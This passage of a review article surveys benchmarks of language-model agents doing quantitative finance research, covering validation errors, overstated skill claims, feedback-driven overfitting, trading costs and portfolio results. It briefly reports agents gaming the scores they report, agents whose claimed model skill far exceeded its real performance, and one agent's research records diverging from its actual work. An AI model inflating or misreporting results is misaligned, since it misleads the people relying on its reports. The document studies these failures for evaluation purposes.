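On Prompt 3, Sonnet and Haiku scored only about 0.06, and their median claims were too high by 0.400 and 0.448. An agent that estimates its model's RankIC at nearly 0.5 has little reason to improve the model. But random validation days alone probably don't explain the poor scores, because at least 13 of Sonnet's 18 random-day runs were on later prompts, and its median scores on Prompts 4 to 7 were between 0.113 and 0.119. The ranking objective may have contributed. By default, LightGBM's usual ranking method focuses on the top of each day's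 list, whereas RankIC covers the whole list. The two best standalone LightGBM runs used ordinary regression to predict each instrument's daily rank.

The test therefore uses the later data to score both the model and the agent's estimate of the model's skill. Two agents could submit models that both score 0.12, where one agent claimed 0.12 and the other claimed 0.50. A leaderboard would rank the models equally, but anyone who relied on the second agent's claim when deciding whether to use its model would badly overrate it. Even a sound estimate can be wrong for a single year. Nearly all the models did badly in the practice year, although most of the time-ordered claims matched the average score over the following four years.

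An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that agents pay more attention to such estimates when these count towards the goal. The agents had to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. When the stated goal was only to rank patients well by risk, the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.172 on average. When the goal also included the accuracy of the probabilities, this error fell to 0.016, and the ranking was as good as before. This was one task with 12 runs per version, and estimating a patient's risk is different from estimating a model's skill, but evaluators in finance could easily try the same change.

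### Validation errors outside finance

Agents make similar mistakes in general machine learning. In *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), a supervising agent inspected another agent's work in Kaggle competitions. The supervisor, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, found invalid cross-validation in 32% of attempts on 38 easier competitions and 57% of attempts on 54 harder ones. The working agent used Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to the strongest models. The rates also include errors that the agent corrected after feedback, and they rely on a language model's judgement.

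Naik and colleagues also found that supervision worked better when the supervisor could run code. On the easier tasks, the best of five attempts then beat 69.0% of human entries on average, compared with 63.0% when the supervisor could only read the files. Recomputing the score can often reveal a leaky split that a written report seldom would.

In medicine, Zhou and colleagues checked whether agents' code used later data to make earlier predictions. They cut off the end of each patient's record and ran the code again. Predictions for the earlier hours changed in 3 of 13 experiments, all from the agent system AIDE.

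One remedy is to give every attempt the same validation split. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, compared the submission with the best validation score to the one with the best hidden test score. The average difference was 1.9 percentile points when an agent worked in one long session and 6.8 when it made separate attempts. They suggest that the agent creates a new split in each separate attempt, which makes the scores hard to compare.

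In a shorter test, a common starting point with a fixed validation method reduced the difference from 5.4 to 2.0 points. Strict written guidelines reduced it to 3.8, but with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 7.3. Shared validation made the estimates more reliable, but the common starting point did not lead to better submissions. It reduced the difference mainly because the best available submissions were worse.

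Researchers disagree about how much harm repeatedly using the same validation data does. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on a system for automated machine-learning research, cites experiments in which choosing submissions by their test scores would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper lists repeated use of the validation data as one cause, along with coding errors and agents that game the scores they report. Luck also accounts for part of any such gap, because the best of many noisy test scores is usually inflated by chance.

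*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found little overfitting in ordinary use. Claude agents tuned models on eight datasets with repeated feedback from a validation set. A fresh agent that received only a 32-token summary of the resulting strategy, and no validation data, could largely match their performance. Agents overfitted seriously when given the validation data and told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on new data.

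The training and validation data in these experiments were independent samples from the same source, which market data are not, but the Everesteer results point to the same conclusion. In 59 of the time-ordered runs, agents tuned their models on the same days they used for their claims, and apart from the unexplained Haiku runs, no claim was more than 0.037 too high. Choosing days at random inflated claims far more than reusing the same days did. But 0.037 is almost a third of a typical score of 0.12, and these agents had less than an hour to tune their models.

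## Turning predictions into a portfolio

In validation, agents try to maximise a rank correlation that covers every instrument in the market. A portfolio earns money only from the instruments it holds, usually the few ranked highest, so an agent can predict returns well on average and still lose money.

Suppose an agent lists ten stocks from its highest score to its lowest, and over the next day they return −1%, 3%, 2.5%, 2%, 1.5%, 1%, 0.5%, 0%, −0.5% and −2%. The order is perfect except for the first stock, which had the second-worst return. That stock is eight places off, and its error pushes eight others off by one place each. The squared differences add up to 64 + 8 = 72, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 72/(10 × 99) = 0.56, which would be spectacular on real data. The ten stocks return 0.7% on average, but the profit depends on how many of them the portfolio rule buys:

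| Stocks held, from the top | Average return | Difference from all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | −1.7 points |
| 2 | 1.0% | +0.3 points |
| 3 | 1.5% | +0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.6% | +0.9 points |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0 |

If the first two stocks swapped returns, the one-stock portfolio would gain 3% instead of losing 1%, but the correlation would rise only from 0.56 to 0.66. Rank correlation also depends only on the order of returns, not their size, so it would still be 0.56 if the second stock had gained 30% instead of 3%.

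### Returns in the sealed year

Qian and colleagues ran nine language models at every supported level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. This gave 38 configurations with feedback, each run once. Their returns in the sealed year, 2024, ranged from −29.4% to 18.4%, while an equal-weight portfolio of the whole market returned 17.1% before costs.

Thirteen of the 38 made money, although one gain rounds to 0.0%. The other 25 did worse than holding only cash all year. Only GPT-6 Sol at medium effort beat the market, with a return of 18.4%.

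The abstract of *Quant-Arena* states that "no model beats the equal-weight market in 2024". This is true of the configuration with the highest research-period score for each model, which in Sol's case returned only 8.6%. But at another effort level, Sol returned 18.4%, little more than a point above the market. This is weak evidence of skill, because it was the best result among 38 configurations, the margin was small, and the account at one point fell 35.9% below its peak. That configuration also had the lowest research-period score of Sol's five, so nobody choosing by that score would have picked it.

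Matching the market was harder than it looks because most accounts held a lot of cash. In 35 of the 38 runs, the average share of money in stocks was between 34% and 48%. Cash earns nothing in this simulator, so an account with a steady 45% in stocks would need those stocks to return about 38% to match the market, even before costs. The evaluator's trading rules probably caused most of the idle cash, since the agents submit only scores and nearly all runs fell in this narrow range.

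These averages are also hard to reconcile with the losses. Several accounts had drawdowns of more than 35%, although the market fell by only 29.6% in early 2024. An account that is half in cash would normally fall less than the market. Either these accounts held far more stock at the time than their average, or their stocks performed exceptionally badly and their trading costs were exceptionally high. Daily exposure figures for each run would show how much of the shortfall came from idle cash and how much from poor stock selection.

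### Good rankings with a weak top

To see where the rankings went wrong, Qian and colleagues sorted the stocks each day into ten equal groups, or deciles, by score and measured their returns the next day. They did this for the highest-scoring configuration of each model. For six of the nine models, returns peaked in the second or third decile, at 0.24% to 0.33% a day, and declined toward the top decile. Across these six, the top decile's daily return ranged from 0.11 percentage points below the bottom decile's to 0.05 points above it.

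GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra did better. Their top deciles beat their bottom deciles by 0.29 and 0.39 points a day, respectively. A fund might profit from such a gap by buying the top decile and shorting the bottom one, but the account in this benchmark can't short. Terra ended the year up 8.4%, about half the market's gain.

Deciles are too coarse to show exactly what the portfolio earned. Each contains about 304 stocks, and the evaluator aims to hold only 75, roughly the top quarter of the top decile. A breakdown within that decile would be more informative.

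Across the 38 runs, the correlation between RankIC and annual return was only 0.09. GLM-5.3 had a RankIC of 0.046 and lost 7.8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a RankIC of −0.002 and gained 4.4%. With so much cash in the accounts and so few stocks in the portfolios, RankIC was almost useless for predicting which agent would make money.

Similar rankings also led to very different portfolios. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.47, but their lists of 75 stocks had about nine in common on a typical day. Even Opus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rankings correlated at 0.94, shared only about 39. Small differences in score determine which stocks make the list, so part of the difference in profit between two agents probably comes from small choices that neither agent had good reason to make.

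The portfolios were more alike in style. Eight of the nine models leaned toward small companies, seven toward companies that were cheap relative to their accounting value, and most toward stocks with low volatility and little trading. Qian and colleagues conclude that style explains little of the difference in results, noting that Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both favoured cheap, low-volatility stocks, but Astra gained 10.7% and Sonnet lost 12.2%. However, Astra held stocks on only 61 days, so the two accounts were not exposed to these styles at the same times. The nine results are also not independent tests, since a bad year for small companies would hurt almost all of the portfolios.

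### Astra's cash rule and Kepler-1

GPT-6 Astra had the highest total score, mainly because it stayed out of the market at the right time. Its program calculates the median return of all stocks over the past five trading days and over the past twenty. It scores stocks only when both figures are positive, and otherwise the account holds cash. Astra added this rule in its fourth candidate, after feedback showed net losses of 12.2% in 2022 and 13.6% in 2023.

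The market reached its low on 6 February 2024, down 29.6%, and Astra bought its first stocks on 28 February. The rule then kept it out of most of the recovery. The market rose by about 66% from its low to the end of the year, and Astra captured 16% of that rise, compared with 73% for Terra. Astra finished 6.3 points behind the market.

This looks like genuine research because the agent saw a problem in its results, added a rule to address it, and the rule worked as intended on data the agent had not received. But following the recent trend is a standard idea, and the sealed year had only one large crash to test it on. In a year of short falls and quick recoveries, the same rule would repeatedly sell after prices had dropped and buy back after they had risen.

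The scoring also seems to favour caution. All three runs that scored above 50 points in total spent most of the year in cash. Two were by Astra, and the third was by Sol at its second-highest effort, which had an average of only 5% of its money in stocks. Sol's market-beating run scored 49.8.

Kepler-1, the proprietary strategy from the company behind the benchmark, shows that a strategy can earn far more with a similar RankIC. Its RankIC was 0.085, below Astra's 0.101, but its account gained 93% in 2024 with a Sharpe ratio of 2.98, compared with a best of 1.89 among the models. Better choices at the very top of the ranking, less trading or good timing could explain the difference. However, the strategy is secret, so its return is not a reliable guide to what an agent could have achieved with the same data and five evaluations.

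### What trading costs do to a signal

*Quant-Arena* estimates market impact from a simulated order book, which lists how many shares traders offer at each price. Suppose sellers offer 1,000 shares at 10.00 yuan, 1,000 at 10.02 and 1,000 at 10.05. Buying 1,000 shares costs 10.00 yuan each, but buying all 3,000 costs 10.023 on average, or 0.23% more, before fees. A strategy that is profitable in a small account can therefore fail in a large one.

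Small accounts are also limited by having to buy shares in lots of 100. An account with one million yuan has about 13,300 yuan for each of 75 stocks, but one lot of a stock that trades at 150 yuan costs 15,000. The unspent money stays in cash or goes to other stocks. The market's 17.1% return includes neither of these effects.

Trading costs especially hurt strategies whose rankings change quickly. Zhang and colleagues combined the factor pools from *Report2Alpha-Bench* into one portfolio per model and simulated trading over 2024–2025. Before costs, the four portfolios beat an index of the tradable stocks by 6.6% to 10.1% a year. They replaced 11% to 19% of their holdings each day. With a cost of 0.1% on every purchase and every sale, their annual returns ranged from 0.5% below the index to 1.7% above it.

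The drop is about as large as the turnover implies. Replacing 15% of the holdings daily, at 0.2% for each sale and the purchase that replaces it, costs 0.03% a day, or 7.3% over about 243 trading days. The calculation leaves out market impact, which would make the result worse for a large fund.

### A passing factor and a profitable portfolio

In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, 19 of 28 factor pools passed, meaning they had a Sharpe ratio of at least 2 on later data. This does not contradict the poor returns in *Quant-Arena*, because a pass depends on a broader and easier comparison than a profit does.

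The scorer compares the top-ranked half of the market with the whole market. The ranking in the ten-stock example would look good by this measure because its top five stocks beat the average by 0.9 points. Holding half the market also spreads the risk over thousands of stocks, which makes a small advantage more consistent and raises its Sharpe ratio.

A high Sharpe ratio can still come with a small profit. Suppose the better half leads the average by 0.02% a day, with a daily volatility of 0.1%. The annualised Sharpe ratio is 0.2 × √250 = 3.2, which is worth about 53 points, but the lead adds up to only 5% a year. At the turnover in the calculation above, trading costs would exceed that gain.

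Because the scorer removes market, industry and style returns, a pool can also pass while its stocks are falling. To earn only the remaining return, a trader would have to cancel out those returns with further trades, such as bets against particular groups of stocks. These trades cost money, and Chinese rules restrict short selling, the usual way to bet against a stock.

Zhang et al. and Qian et al. also tested mostly different models, over different but overlapping periods, and with very different amounts of guidance. Their results would be compatible even without these differences, because agents can find a real signal that is spread thinly across thousands of stocks and is too weak to cover the cost of daily trading.

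The obvious remedy is to trade less, for example by keeping a stock until its score has dropped well below that of its replacement. In *Quant-Arena*, the evaluator controls the portfolio, so an agent can reduce trading only by making its scores change more slowly. A benchmark that let agents design the trading rule would show whether they can turn the same signal into more profit.

### Simulated and real fills

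A fill is the execution of an order at a given price and quantity. A simulator can only estimate the fills an order would have received, and that estimate can affect the result. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, tested this by having five language models trade in artificial markets over 24 generally rising days, using two simulators. One filled every order immediately and in full. The other delayed orders, limited them to 5% of trading volume, and raised their cost when they were large or the market was volatile.

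To isolate the effect of the fills, Xue recorded the models' decisions and replayed them in both simulators. This was necessary because the models' decisions also vary between runs. In 450 pairs of runs, one in each simulator, the decisions matched throughout in only 19.8%. With the decisions held fixed, the worse fills reduced the average return by 1.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 2.3), from a baseline of 16.4%.

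The experiment did not settle whether worse fills change the ranking of the models. Deepseek-v4-pro seemed unaffected by bad fills because it traded in almost none of the replays. Similarly, the small drawdowns in Astra's and Sol's cash-heavy runs partly reflect how little those agents had at risk.

A frozen program's scores do not depend on how the evaluator filled earlier orders. Qian and colleagues could therefore easily rerun all 38 programs with half or twice the market impact and report how many would have beaten the market.

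*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that how orders are filled is not always the main problem. It followed several hundred agents in actual use, which traded mainly cryptocurrency contracts from June to August 2026. Most had $10,000 of virtual money and traded at live prices in a simulator, where conditions were easier than in a real market. The simulator filled orders at the current price with no slippage, the difference between the price a trader expects and the price the trader gets. It also ignored the regular payments between buyers and sellers of these contracts, and it closed failing positions much later than the real exchange would.

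Even so, the agents lost a combined $217,000 in the first seven weeks. The platform had changed its fee per trade twice, from 0.045% to 0.145% and then to 0.055%, so Barton and colleagues recalculated all results at 0.055%. With no fee, the agents would still have lost $148,000. Better execution could not have made them profitable, because their trades lost money before costs.

The record includes 5,035 fills with real money, but Barton and colleagues analyse them together with the simulated fills and so do not measure how much simulated and real profits differ for the same decisions. In an earlier contest on their other platform, agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days and paid a 2.3% fee on every swap. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, but that contest had different tokens, costs and agents, so it cannot replace a direct comparison.

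The agents also sized their trades badly. Their median leverage (the size of a position relative to the money backing it) was 5 in every group of positions from the calmest to the most volatile, although the most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest. The median return per position fell from −0.11% in the calmest group to −0.98% in the most volatile. The language models only partly explain the poor sizing, since leverage closely followed a risk setting that users chose.

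Almost half of the positions that were up by at least 3% at some point within a day closed at a loss. Barton and colleagues compared the agents' own exits with a fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, mainly by preventing very large losses. Exit rules limited the damage from poor predictions, but none of the 16 tested would have made the agents profitable.

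### How much to stake

Bencsik and colleagues let agents decide how much to risk on their predictions, but the bets are simpler than positions in a real portfolio. The agents hold no futures and pay no trading costs, and there is no limit on how much money a model can handle. A 20% return here is therefore not comparable to a 20% return on the stock market.

In the two experiments that compared models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 returned 20.2% on average, Kimi K3 11.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.2%, with 16 agents per model. The company's benchmark returned 28.2%. The split of the gaps shows that Kimi and Sol fell behind for different reasons:

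| Part of the gap to Opus 5.5, in points | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the prediction models | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Staking | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Missed rounds | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Total (with rounding) | 9.1 | 18.1 |

After correction for all the tests in the study, the gap between Opus and Sol is still significant, but the gap between Opus and Kimi is not. The division of the Opus-Kimi gap into three nearly equal parts is therefore only a rough description of these 32 agents.

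Agents missed rounds because they did not stake, and eight of the 16 Sol agents and two of the 16 Kimi agents never staked at all. In the second of the two experiments, the agents that never staked had ended their turn while still building models, and nothing prompted them to resume. A harness that sent a reminder before each round might have prevented this, so the missing returns do not necessarily reflect what the language models could have done. In a later experiment with four Claude models, two of the eight Opus agents and all eight Haiku 4.5 agents also never staked.

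An agent that takes part usually does best by staking its full balance every round. With a typical score of 0.055 in each of the four rounds, this turns $10 into about $12.40, while staking half each time produces $11.15 (10 × 1.0275⁴). Holding money back helps only in rounds with a negative score, and the platform does not penalise volatility.

Most agents acted accordingly. Those that could choose staked an average of 85% of their balance in the first round and 99% after that. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 Opus agents that could choose staked everything in every round. Their average return was almost the same as under instructions to stake everything, although with so few agents, Bencsik and colleagues cannot rule out a difference of up to 3.2 points either way. The platform is therefore a weak test of position sizing, because it does not require agents to take smaller positions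 when risk is higher, the skill that the cryptocurrency agents lacked.

The staking decisions that lost the most money were about whether to invert a model's predictions, which turns the highest-ranked instrument into the lowest. In the practice year, relationships in the data ran against the longer history, so many sound models scored below zero. Eight agents responded by staking on inverted predictions, five of them even though their own validation had shown a positive result. Of the 25 inverted stakes, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the 714 others.

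Earnings on the platform also depended on the kind of model. Opus agents returned 22.7% with signed equal-weight models and 17.6% with LightGBM, although LightGBM had been at least as accurate in the standalone tests. About 69% of the gap in score came from the two originality terms, because the LightGBM predictions were closer to the company's benchmark. Something similar could happen in a real market if many funds traded on the same prediction and used up its profit.

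At the hackathons, each participant's agent started with $50. In New York, 14 of the 49 participants never had a scored round, so agents missed rounds there as well as in the controlled experiments. The median return was 33.0% and the best was 75.6%, while the company's simulated benchmark returned 94.6%. In London, where the data were different, the median was 37.0% and the best was 174.5%.

Inverting predictions also lost money in the first New York round. Five agents that staked on inverted models lost between 10.1% and 34.3%, while six that kept the original direction gained between 11.9% and 21.8%. In seven cases, an agent later calculated what a different staking plan would have earned, and the alternative was always better. Where the difference was largest, the agent earned 5.2% but would have earned 80.0% with the same models if it had not inverted them in the first round. A single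 decision made after the modelling is finished can therefore greatly change what the same predictions earn. The seven cases are not a reliable guide to how often staking goes wrong, because agents or their users are probably more likely to make such a calculation after a bad result.

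## What agents do with feedback over many rounds

After a disappointing backtest, an agent can use the feedback to find out what is wrong with its idea, or it can keep adjusting the strategy until its results improve. Both raise the score in the research period, so researchers can distinguish them only by testing the strategy on later data.

### What five evaluations are worth

*Quant-Arena* (Qian and colleagues) compared each model's best one-shot run, which had no feedback, with its best iterative run, which had up to five evaluations. The total score was higher with feedback for all nine models, and the average rose from 36.5 to 43.6. The return in 2024, the sealed year, rose for only four models (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and fell for the other five. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 13.1 points in the research period with feedback, but its 2024 return was 13.6 percentage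 points lower.

On average, feedback added 10.4 points to the research-period score and 5.7 to the sealed-period score. Qian and colleagues conclude that part of what the agents learned applied only to 2022–2023. That is plausible, but the scoring rule for the sealed period is unpublished, so points in the two periods may not be comparable.

This comparison also has a selection problem, because the "best" run is the one with the highest total score, and 70% of that score comes from the sealed year. GPT-5.6 Terra's six one-shot runs scored between 21.0 and 42.1, and only the top one, which may have been better or just luckier, entered the comparison. A fairer comparison pairs every iterative run with the one-shot run of the same model at the same reasoning effort. At each model's highest effort, the iterative run scored higher for all nine models, averaging 40.9 against 30.2, and earned a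 higher return for six. Across all 38 pairs, the iterative run had the higher score in 34 and the higher return in 26.

The average return over the 38 pairs improved from −12.3% to −4.0%, but the published results show that the gain was very uneven:

| Model | Pairs in which feedback raised the 2024 return | Average return, one-shot | Average return, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5 of 5 | −19.8% | 6.8% |
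| GPT-6 Astra | 5 of 5 | −12.1% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 of 6 | −11.5% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 of 4 | −22.2% | −13.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 of 2 | −9.8% | −8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 5 | −7.6% | −6.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 2 of 3 | −18.1% | −18.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 of 3 | −5.3% | −9.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 5 | −4.0% | −9.4% |

Feedback helped the three GPT models a great deal and DeepSeek somewhat. The other five models earned about the same or less with it. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the least unprofitable programs without feedback but did worse with it. Each comparison uses only one run with feedback and one without, so small differences mean little. Some of the gain for Astra and Sol also came from runs that stayed mostly in cash.

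An iterative run also gets several attempts, which could raise its score even if the agent learned nothing from the feedback. One way to test this is to have the agent write five unrelated programs and keep the one with the best research-period score. Qian and colleagues did not run this control, but their results allow a rough version of it, because each model wrote between two and six one-shot programs, one per effort level. One-shot programs scored an average of 30.1 on the sealed year across the nine models. Choosing each model's program with the highest research-period score raises this average to 31.8, while iterative runs averaged 36.6. Extra attempts would therefore explain about a quarter of the gain. The estimate is crude because the programs came from different effort levels, but it suggests that the feedback itself was useful.

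Feedback was mostly useful for repairing bad first candidates. Qian and colleagues tracked the best research-period return so far in each model's highest-scoring run. The median improvement over the first candidate was 6.5 percentage points after the second candidate and only 7.0 at the end of the run. In four of the nine runs, no later candidate beat the second. The average improvement was 36.5 points by the fifth candidate, but only three runs got that far. DeepSeek and Sol also raised the average, because they started about 45 points behind the market and gained 57.1 and 50.7 points. Without those two, the average improvement by the end of a run was 6.5 points.

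A strategy that trails the market by 45 points a year usually has an obvious error, and fixing it should help in any year. DeepSeek and Sol were indeed among the four models with higher returns in 2024. A six-point improvement on a candidate whose return was already close to the market's could easily be chance, especially since the best result so far can only go up.

### Similar starts and different endings

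Agents in *Report2Alpha-Bench* have seven rounds, more detailed feedback and many more candidates. The four models began from similar report baselines and ended far apart:

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report baseline | 31.0 | 17.0 | 28.1 | 25.5 |
| Final factor pool | 74.7 | 56.6 | 35.8 | 26.2 |
| Sharpe ratio of the 20 best candidates, research period | 3.93 | 3.83 | 3.73 | 3.67 |
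| Sharpe ratio of the same candidates, later data | 3.24 | 2.78 | 2.29 | 2.03 |
| Revisions that beat every factor they built on, research period | 36% | 34% | 41% | 47% |
| Correlation between candidates of the same round | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Hypotheses in the first and last round | 40 and 15 | 22 and 11 | 41 and 6 | 49 and 11 |

The six later rounds produced 90 of the 106 factors in the final pools. These rounds added an average of 23 points across all 28 runs, with a 95% interval from 16.9 to 31.6. The two GPT models accounted for nearly all of that gain.

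The fifth row shows why an agent can't easily notice that it is going wrong. Muse Spark's average score rose by 0.7 points, although its revisions improved on their predecessors more often than any other model's by the only measure available during research. Anyone watching the four runs live would have thought that Muse Spark was learning fastest.

In two of its runs, the extra rounds left the final pool with a lower score than the first-round baseline. This didn't happen in the other 12 runs with factors in both pools. In one of the two, on a report about sudden surges in trading volume, each pool contained a single factor, but the score fell from 73.6 to 61.9. The selection rule first adds the factor with the highest research-period Sharpe ratio, so a later variant replaced the first-round factor, even though the first-round factor went on to do better.

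The number of hypotheses an agent proposed does not explain its ranking. Terra proposed the fewest, a median of 97 per run, and came second, while Muse Spark proposed the most, 210, and came last.

### Do varied ideas cause better scores?

Zhang and colleagues think the diversity of ideas matters more. To measure diversity, they correlate the daily research-period returns of every pair of candidates that an agent tested in the same round. They average these correlations within each round and then across rounds. A low average means the candidates made and lost money on different days, so they were probably different ideas. Across the 28 runs, the rank correlation between this average and the final score was −0.43 (p = 0.024), so runs with more varied candidates tended to score higher.

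Part of this relationship follows from the way the benchmark scores a run. The scorer combines the factors in a pool, and combining factors that fail on different days reduces volatility. If n factors have the same Sharpe ratio S, the same volatility and a correlation of ρ with each other, an equal mix of their returns has a Sharpe ratio of

S × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Six factors, each with a ratio of 2.5, have a combined ratio of about 3.9 when ρ is 0.3 and 3.1 when ρ is 0.6. That is a difference of 14 points on the benchmark's scale, even though the individual factors are equally good in both cases. Repetitive ideas also lead to a smaller pool because of the rule against similar factors.

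But the benefit of combining varied factors can't fully explain the difference. The 20 best candidates in the table above were each scored alone, so diversity had no direct effect on their scores, yet the GPT models' candidates still held up much better on later data. Either varied research leads to sounder factors, or the models that do it are better at finding sound factors for some other reason.

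The 28 runs are not enough to show whether varied ideas lead to higher scores. They come from only four models, and the two with varied ideas are also the two with high scores, so any other strength that raised the GPT models' scores would produce the same correlation. The evidence would be more convincing if the correlation held among the seven runs of a single model. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because an agent with several promising directions has a reason to pursue them all, while an agent with only one will naturally work on variants of it.

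To separate these explanations, an evaluator could give the same model the same report under two rules, one that rejects any hypothesis too similar to the others in its round and one that accepts every hypothesis. If individual candidates scored higher on later data under the first rule, diversity would be a cause of the higher scores.

### Two agents and a report on candlestick patterns

Two runs on report D1 in the benchmark illustrate the difference. The report describes a method for predicting returns by searching past price charts for patterns that resemble the current one, but it leaves out key parameters. Sol and DeepSeek both noticed the gaps and planned how to fill them.

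Sol treated the report's idea as a chain of conditions and broke it into seven components. In the first round it tested 26 hypotheses, five of which were controls that changed only one thing. DeepSeek treated the idea as a model to tune, and its 36 hypotheses mostly varied the window length, the prediction horizon and the way similarity was measured. Neither agent found anything good enough for the factor pool in this round.

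Sol's controls then showed that removing some of the components did not change the results. Pattern similarity apparently did not produce the returns, so Sol abandoned the report's explanation and turned to another idea from its first round, based on price movements within the day. It kept proposing 18 to 26 hypotheses per round, and the share of controls grew from 5 of 26 in the first round to 14 of 21 in the last. DeepSeek stayed with its strongest branch even after its controls showed little room for improvement. It dropped to between 6 and 11 hypotheses per round, and in the last two rounds it mostly combined existing branches.

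Sol ended with three factors and a score of 82.1. DeepSeek's best candidate had a research-period Sharpe ratio of 2.29, below the minimum of 3, so its pool was empty and it scored 0.

Removing one component of a strategy tests an explanation for its returns. In the rebound strategy, an agent could drop the volume feature and rank stocks only by their fall over the past week. If the returns did not change, heavy trading would not be the reason for the rebound, and tuning the volume window would not help. Comparing the two versions is also less noisy than running a single backtest. If each version has a daily volatility of 1% and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a volatility of √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.45%, so an agent needs a fifth as many days to measure the difference as to measure either return with the same precision.

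Zhang and colleagues picked this pair because its scores were the furthest apart of any pair on the same report, so it illustrates a mechanism rather than a typical case. DeepSeek's failure also differs from overfitting. DeepSeek found nothing that looked good, even in the research period, so its empty pool was accurate. Muse Spark also scored 0 on this report, but with a factor whose Sharpe ratio was 3.27 in the research period and 0.29 afterwards. The benchmark scores the two results equally, although a fund would much prefer DeepSeek's.

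Other runs fit the pattern. On the report about volume surges, Sol removed the conditions one at a time and found that the surge itself, the report's main subject, was unnecessary. On a report about large investors, Sol tested 21 to 29 varied hypotheses in each later round and put nine factors into a pool that scored 94.3. DeepSeek tested only two to four per round from the third round on, and nearly all of them changed the weights of three existing factors. It scored 53.8.

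This method came from the long prompt on how to do research that all four agents received. The prompt includes a request for such controls, a warning that a small difference between two versions of a factor is no reason to prefer one, and a recommendation to choose parameter values whose neighbouring values perform about as well. Sol's advantage may therefore come from following demanding instructions for seven hours, which is valuable but different from knowing how to do research. Zhang and colleagues plan to repeat the runs with only the practical instructions, which would show how much of the method the models come up with on their own.

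### More reasoning and more tokens

Higher reasoning effort did not reliably improve results in *Quant-Arena*. Six of the nine models had their best iterative run below the highest effort. Opus scored 44.3 at medium and 41.4 at its maximum, and Kimi K3 scored 38.3 at low and 31.9 at its maximum. Without feedback, only one model did best at its highest effort. If effort made no difference, two or three of the nine would do best at the highest effort by chance.

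The average results suggest that more reasoning helps slightly when agents receive feedback. From the lowest reasoning effort to the highest, the average iterative score rose from 36.0 to 40.9, while the average one-shot score fell from 32.8 to 30.2. Most of the rise came from Terra and DeepSeek, whose lowest setting was no reasoning. In the iterative track, these two clearly did better with some reasoning than with none, but there is little sign that the highest settings were worth their cost.

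Qian and colleagues suggest that reasoning effort affects scores through a few large design choices. Astra scored 43.7 at its third-highest effort level and 51.3 at its second-highest, where it added the rule that kept it in cash for most of 2024. With one run per setting, it is unclear whether the extra reasoning produced the rule or Astra would sometimes have found it anyway.

Agents that used more tokens also didn't always score higher. A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of one. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Sol processed 67 million tokens per report. Terra came second, though it used only 32 million and took about a third of the time. DeepSeek used 180 million and scored less than half as much as Sol.

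These token totals are a poor measure of how much an agent thought. About 99% of the tokens are input, because the model rereads the conversation every time it runs a command. DeepSeek's total is high mainly because it made 1,210 tool calls in a typical run, compared with 387 for Sol and 296 for Terra. The comparison is also between different models, so it shows that a large token budget doesn't make up for weaker research ability, but not whether Sol would have done worse with half the tokens.

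### Keeping track for several hours

An agent can also lose track of its work during a run of up to eight hours. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, in a step called compaction. A bad summary could make the agent repeat failed experiments or work from a wrong description of a factor.

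Compaction did little visible harm here. Sol's conversations were compacted four times in every run, 28 times in all, and Zhang and colleagues found no errors in its records afterwards. DeepSeek has a context window twice as large as Sol's and seldom needed compaction, but did much worse. Muse Spark has the smallest window and needed 3 to 14 compactions per run. Its research records stopped matching its actual work in one run, and the workflow sent back its output for rewriting four times.

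Debugging loops were not decisive either, since DeepSeek had one on the volume-surge report and still scored 76.0. The most damaging engineering failure was Muse Spark's look-ahead error, which was unrelated to having a long memory.

This is a fairly easy test of endurance, though. The workflow divides each run into 24 sessions and stores the results in files, and the prompt requires the agent to copy its full tree of experiments into every new round. An agent that had to organise its own notes might forget much more.

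*QRAFTI* (Lim, Muthuraman and Sury, 2026) tested planning on a long task more directly. Its agents had to rebuild two well-known factors, value and momentum, from multi-step written descriptions. In one version, the agent drafted, criticised and revised a plan before starting work. This raised the average similarity between its first attempt and the reference from 0.74 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the extra planning, the best of five attempts still reached 0.98, so planning mostly saved the agent from having to try again. The test covers only two tasks with known answers. Careful planning can help an agent build the factor it intended, but it can't be used to tell whether that factor will predict returns.

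### A system that changes direction

Developers of research agents report similar patterns in their own systems, usually with less protection against overfitting. *R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that alternates between inventing factors and improving the prediction model. After each experiment, one component analyses the result and another uses the whole history to propose the next hypothesis.

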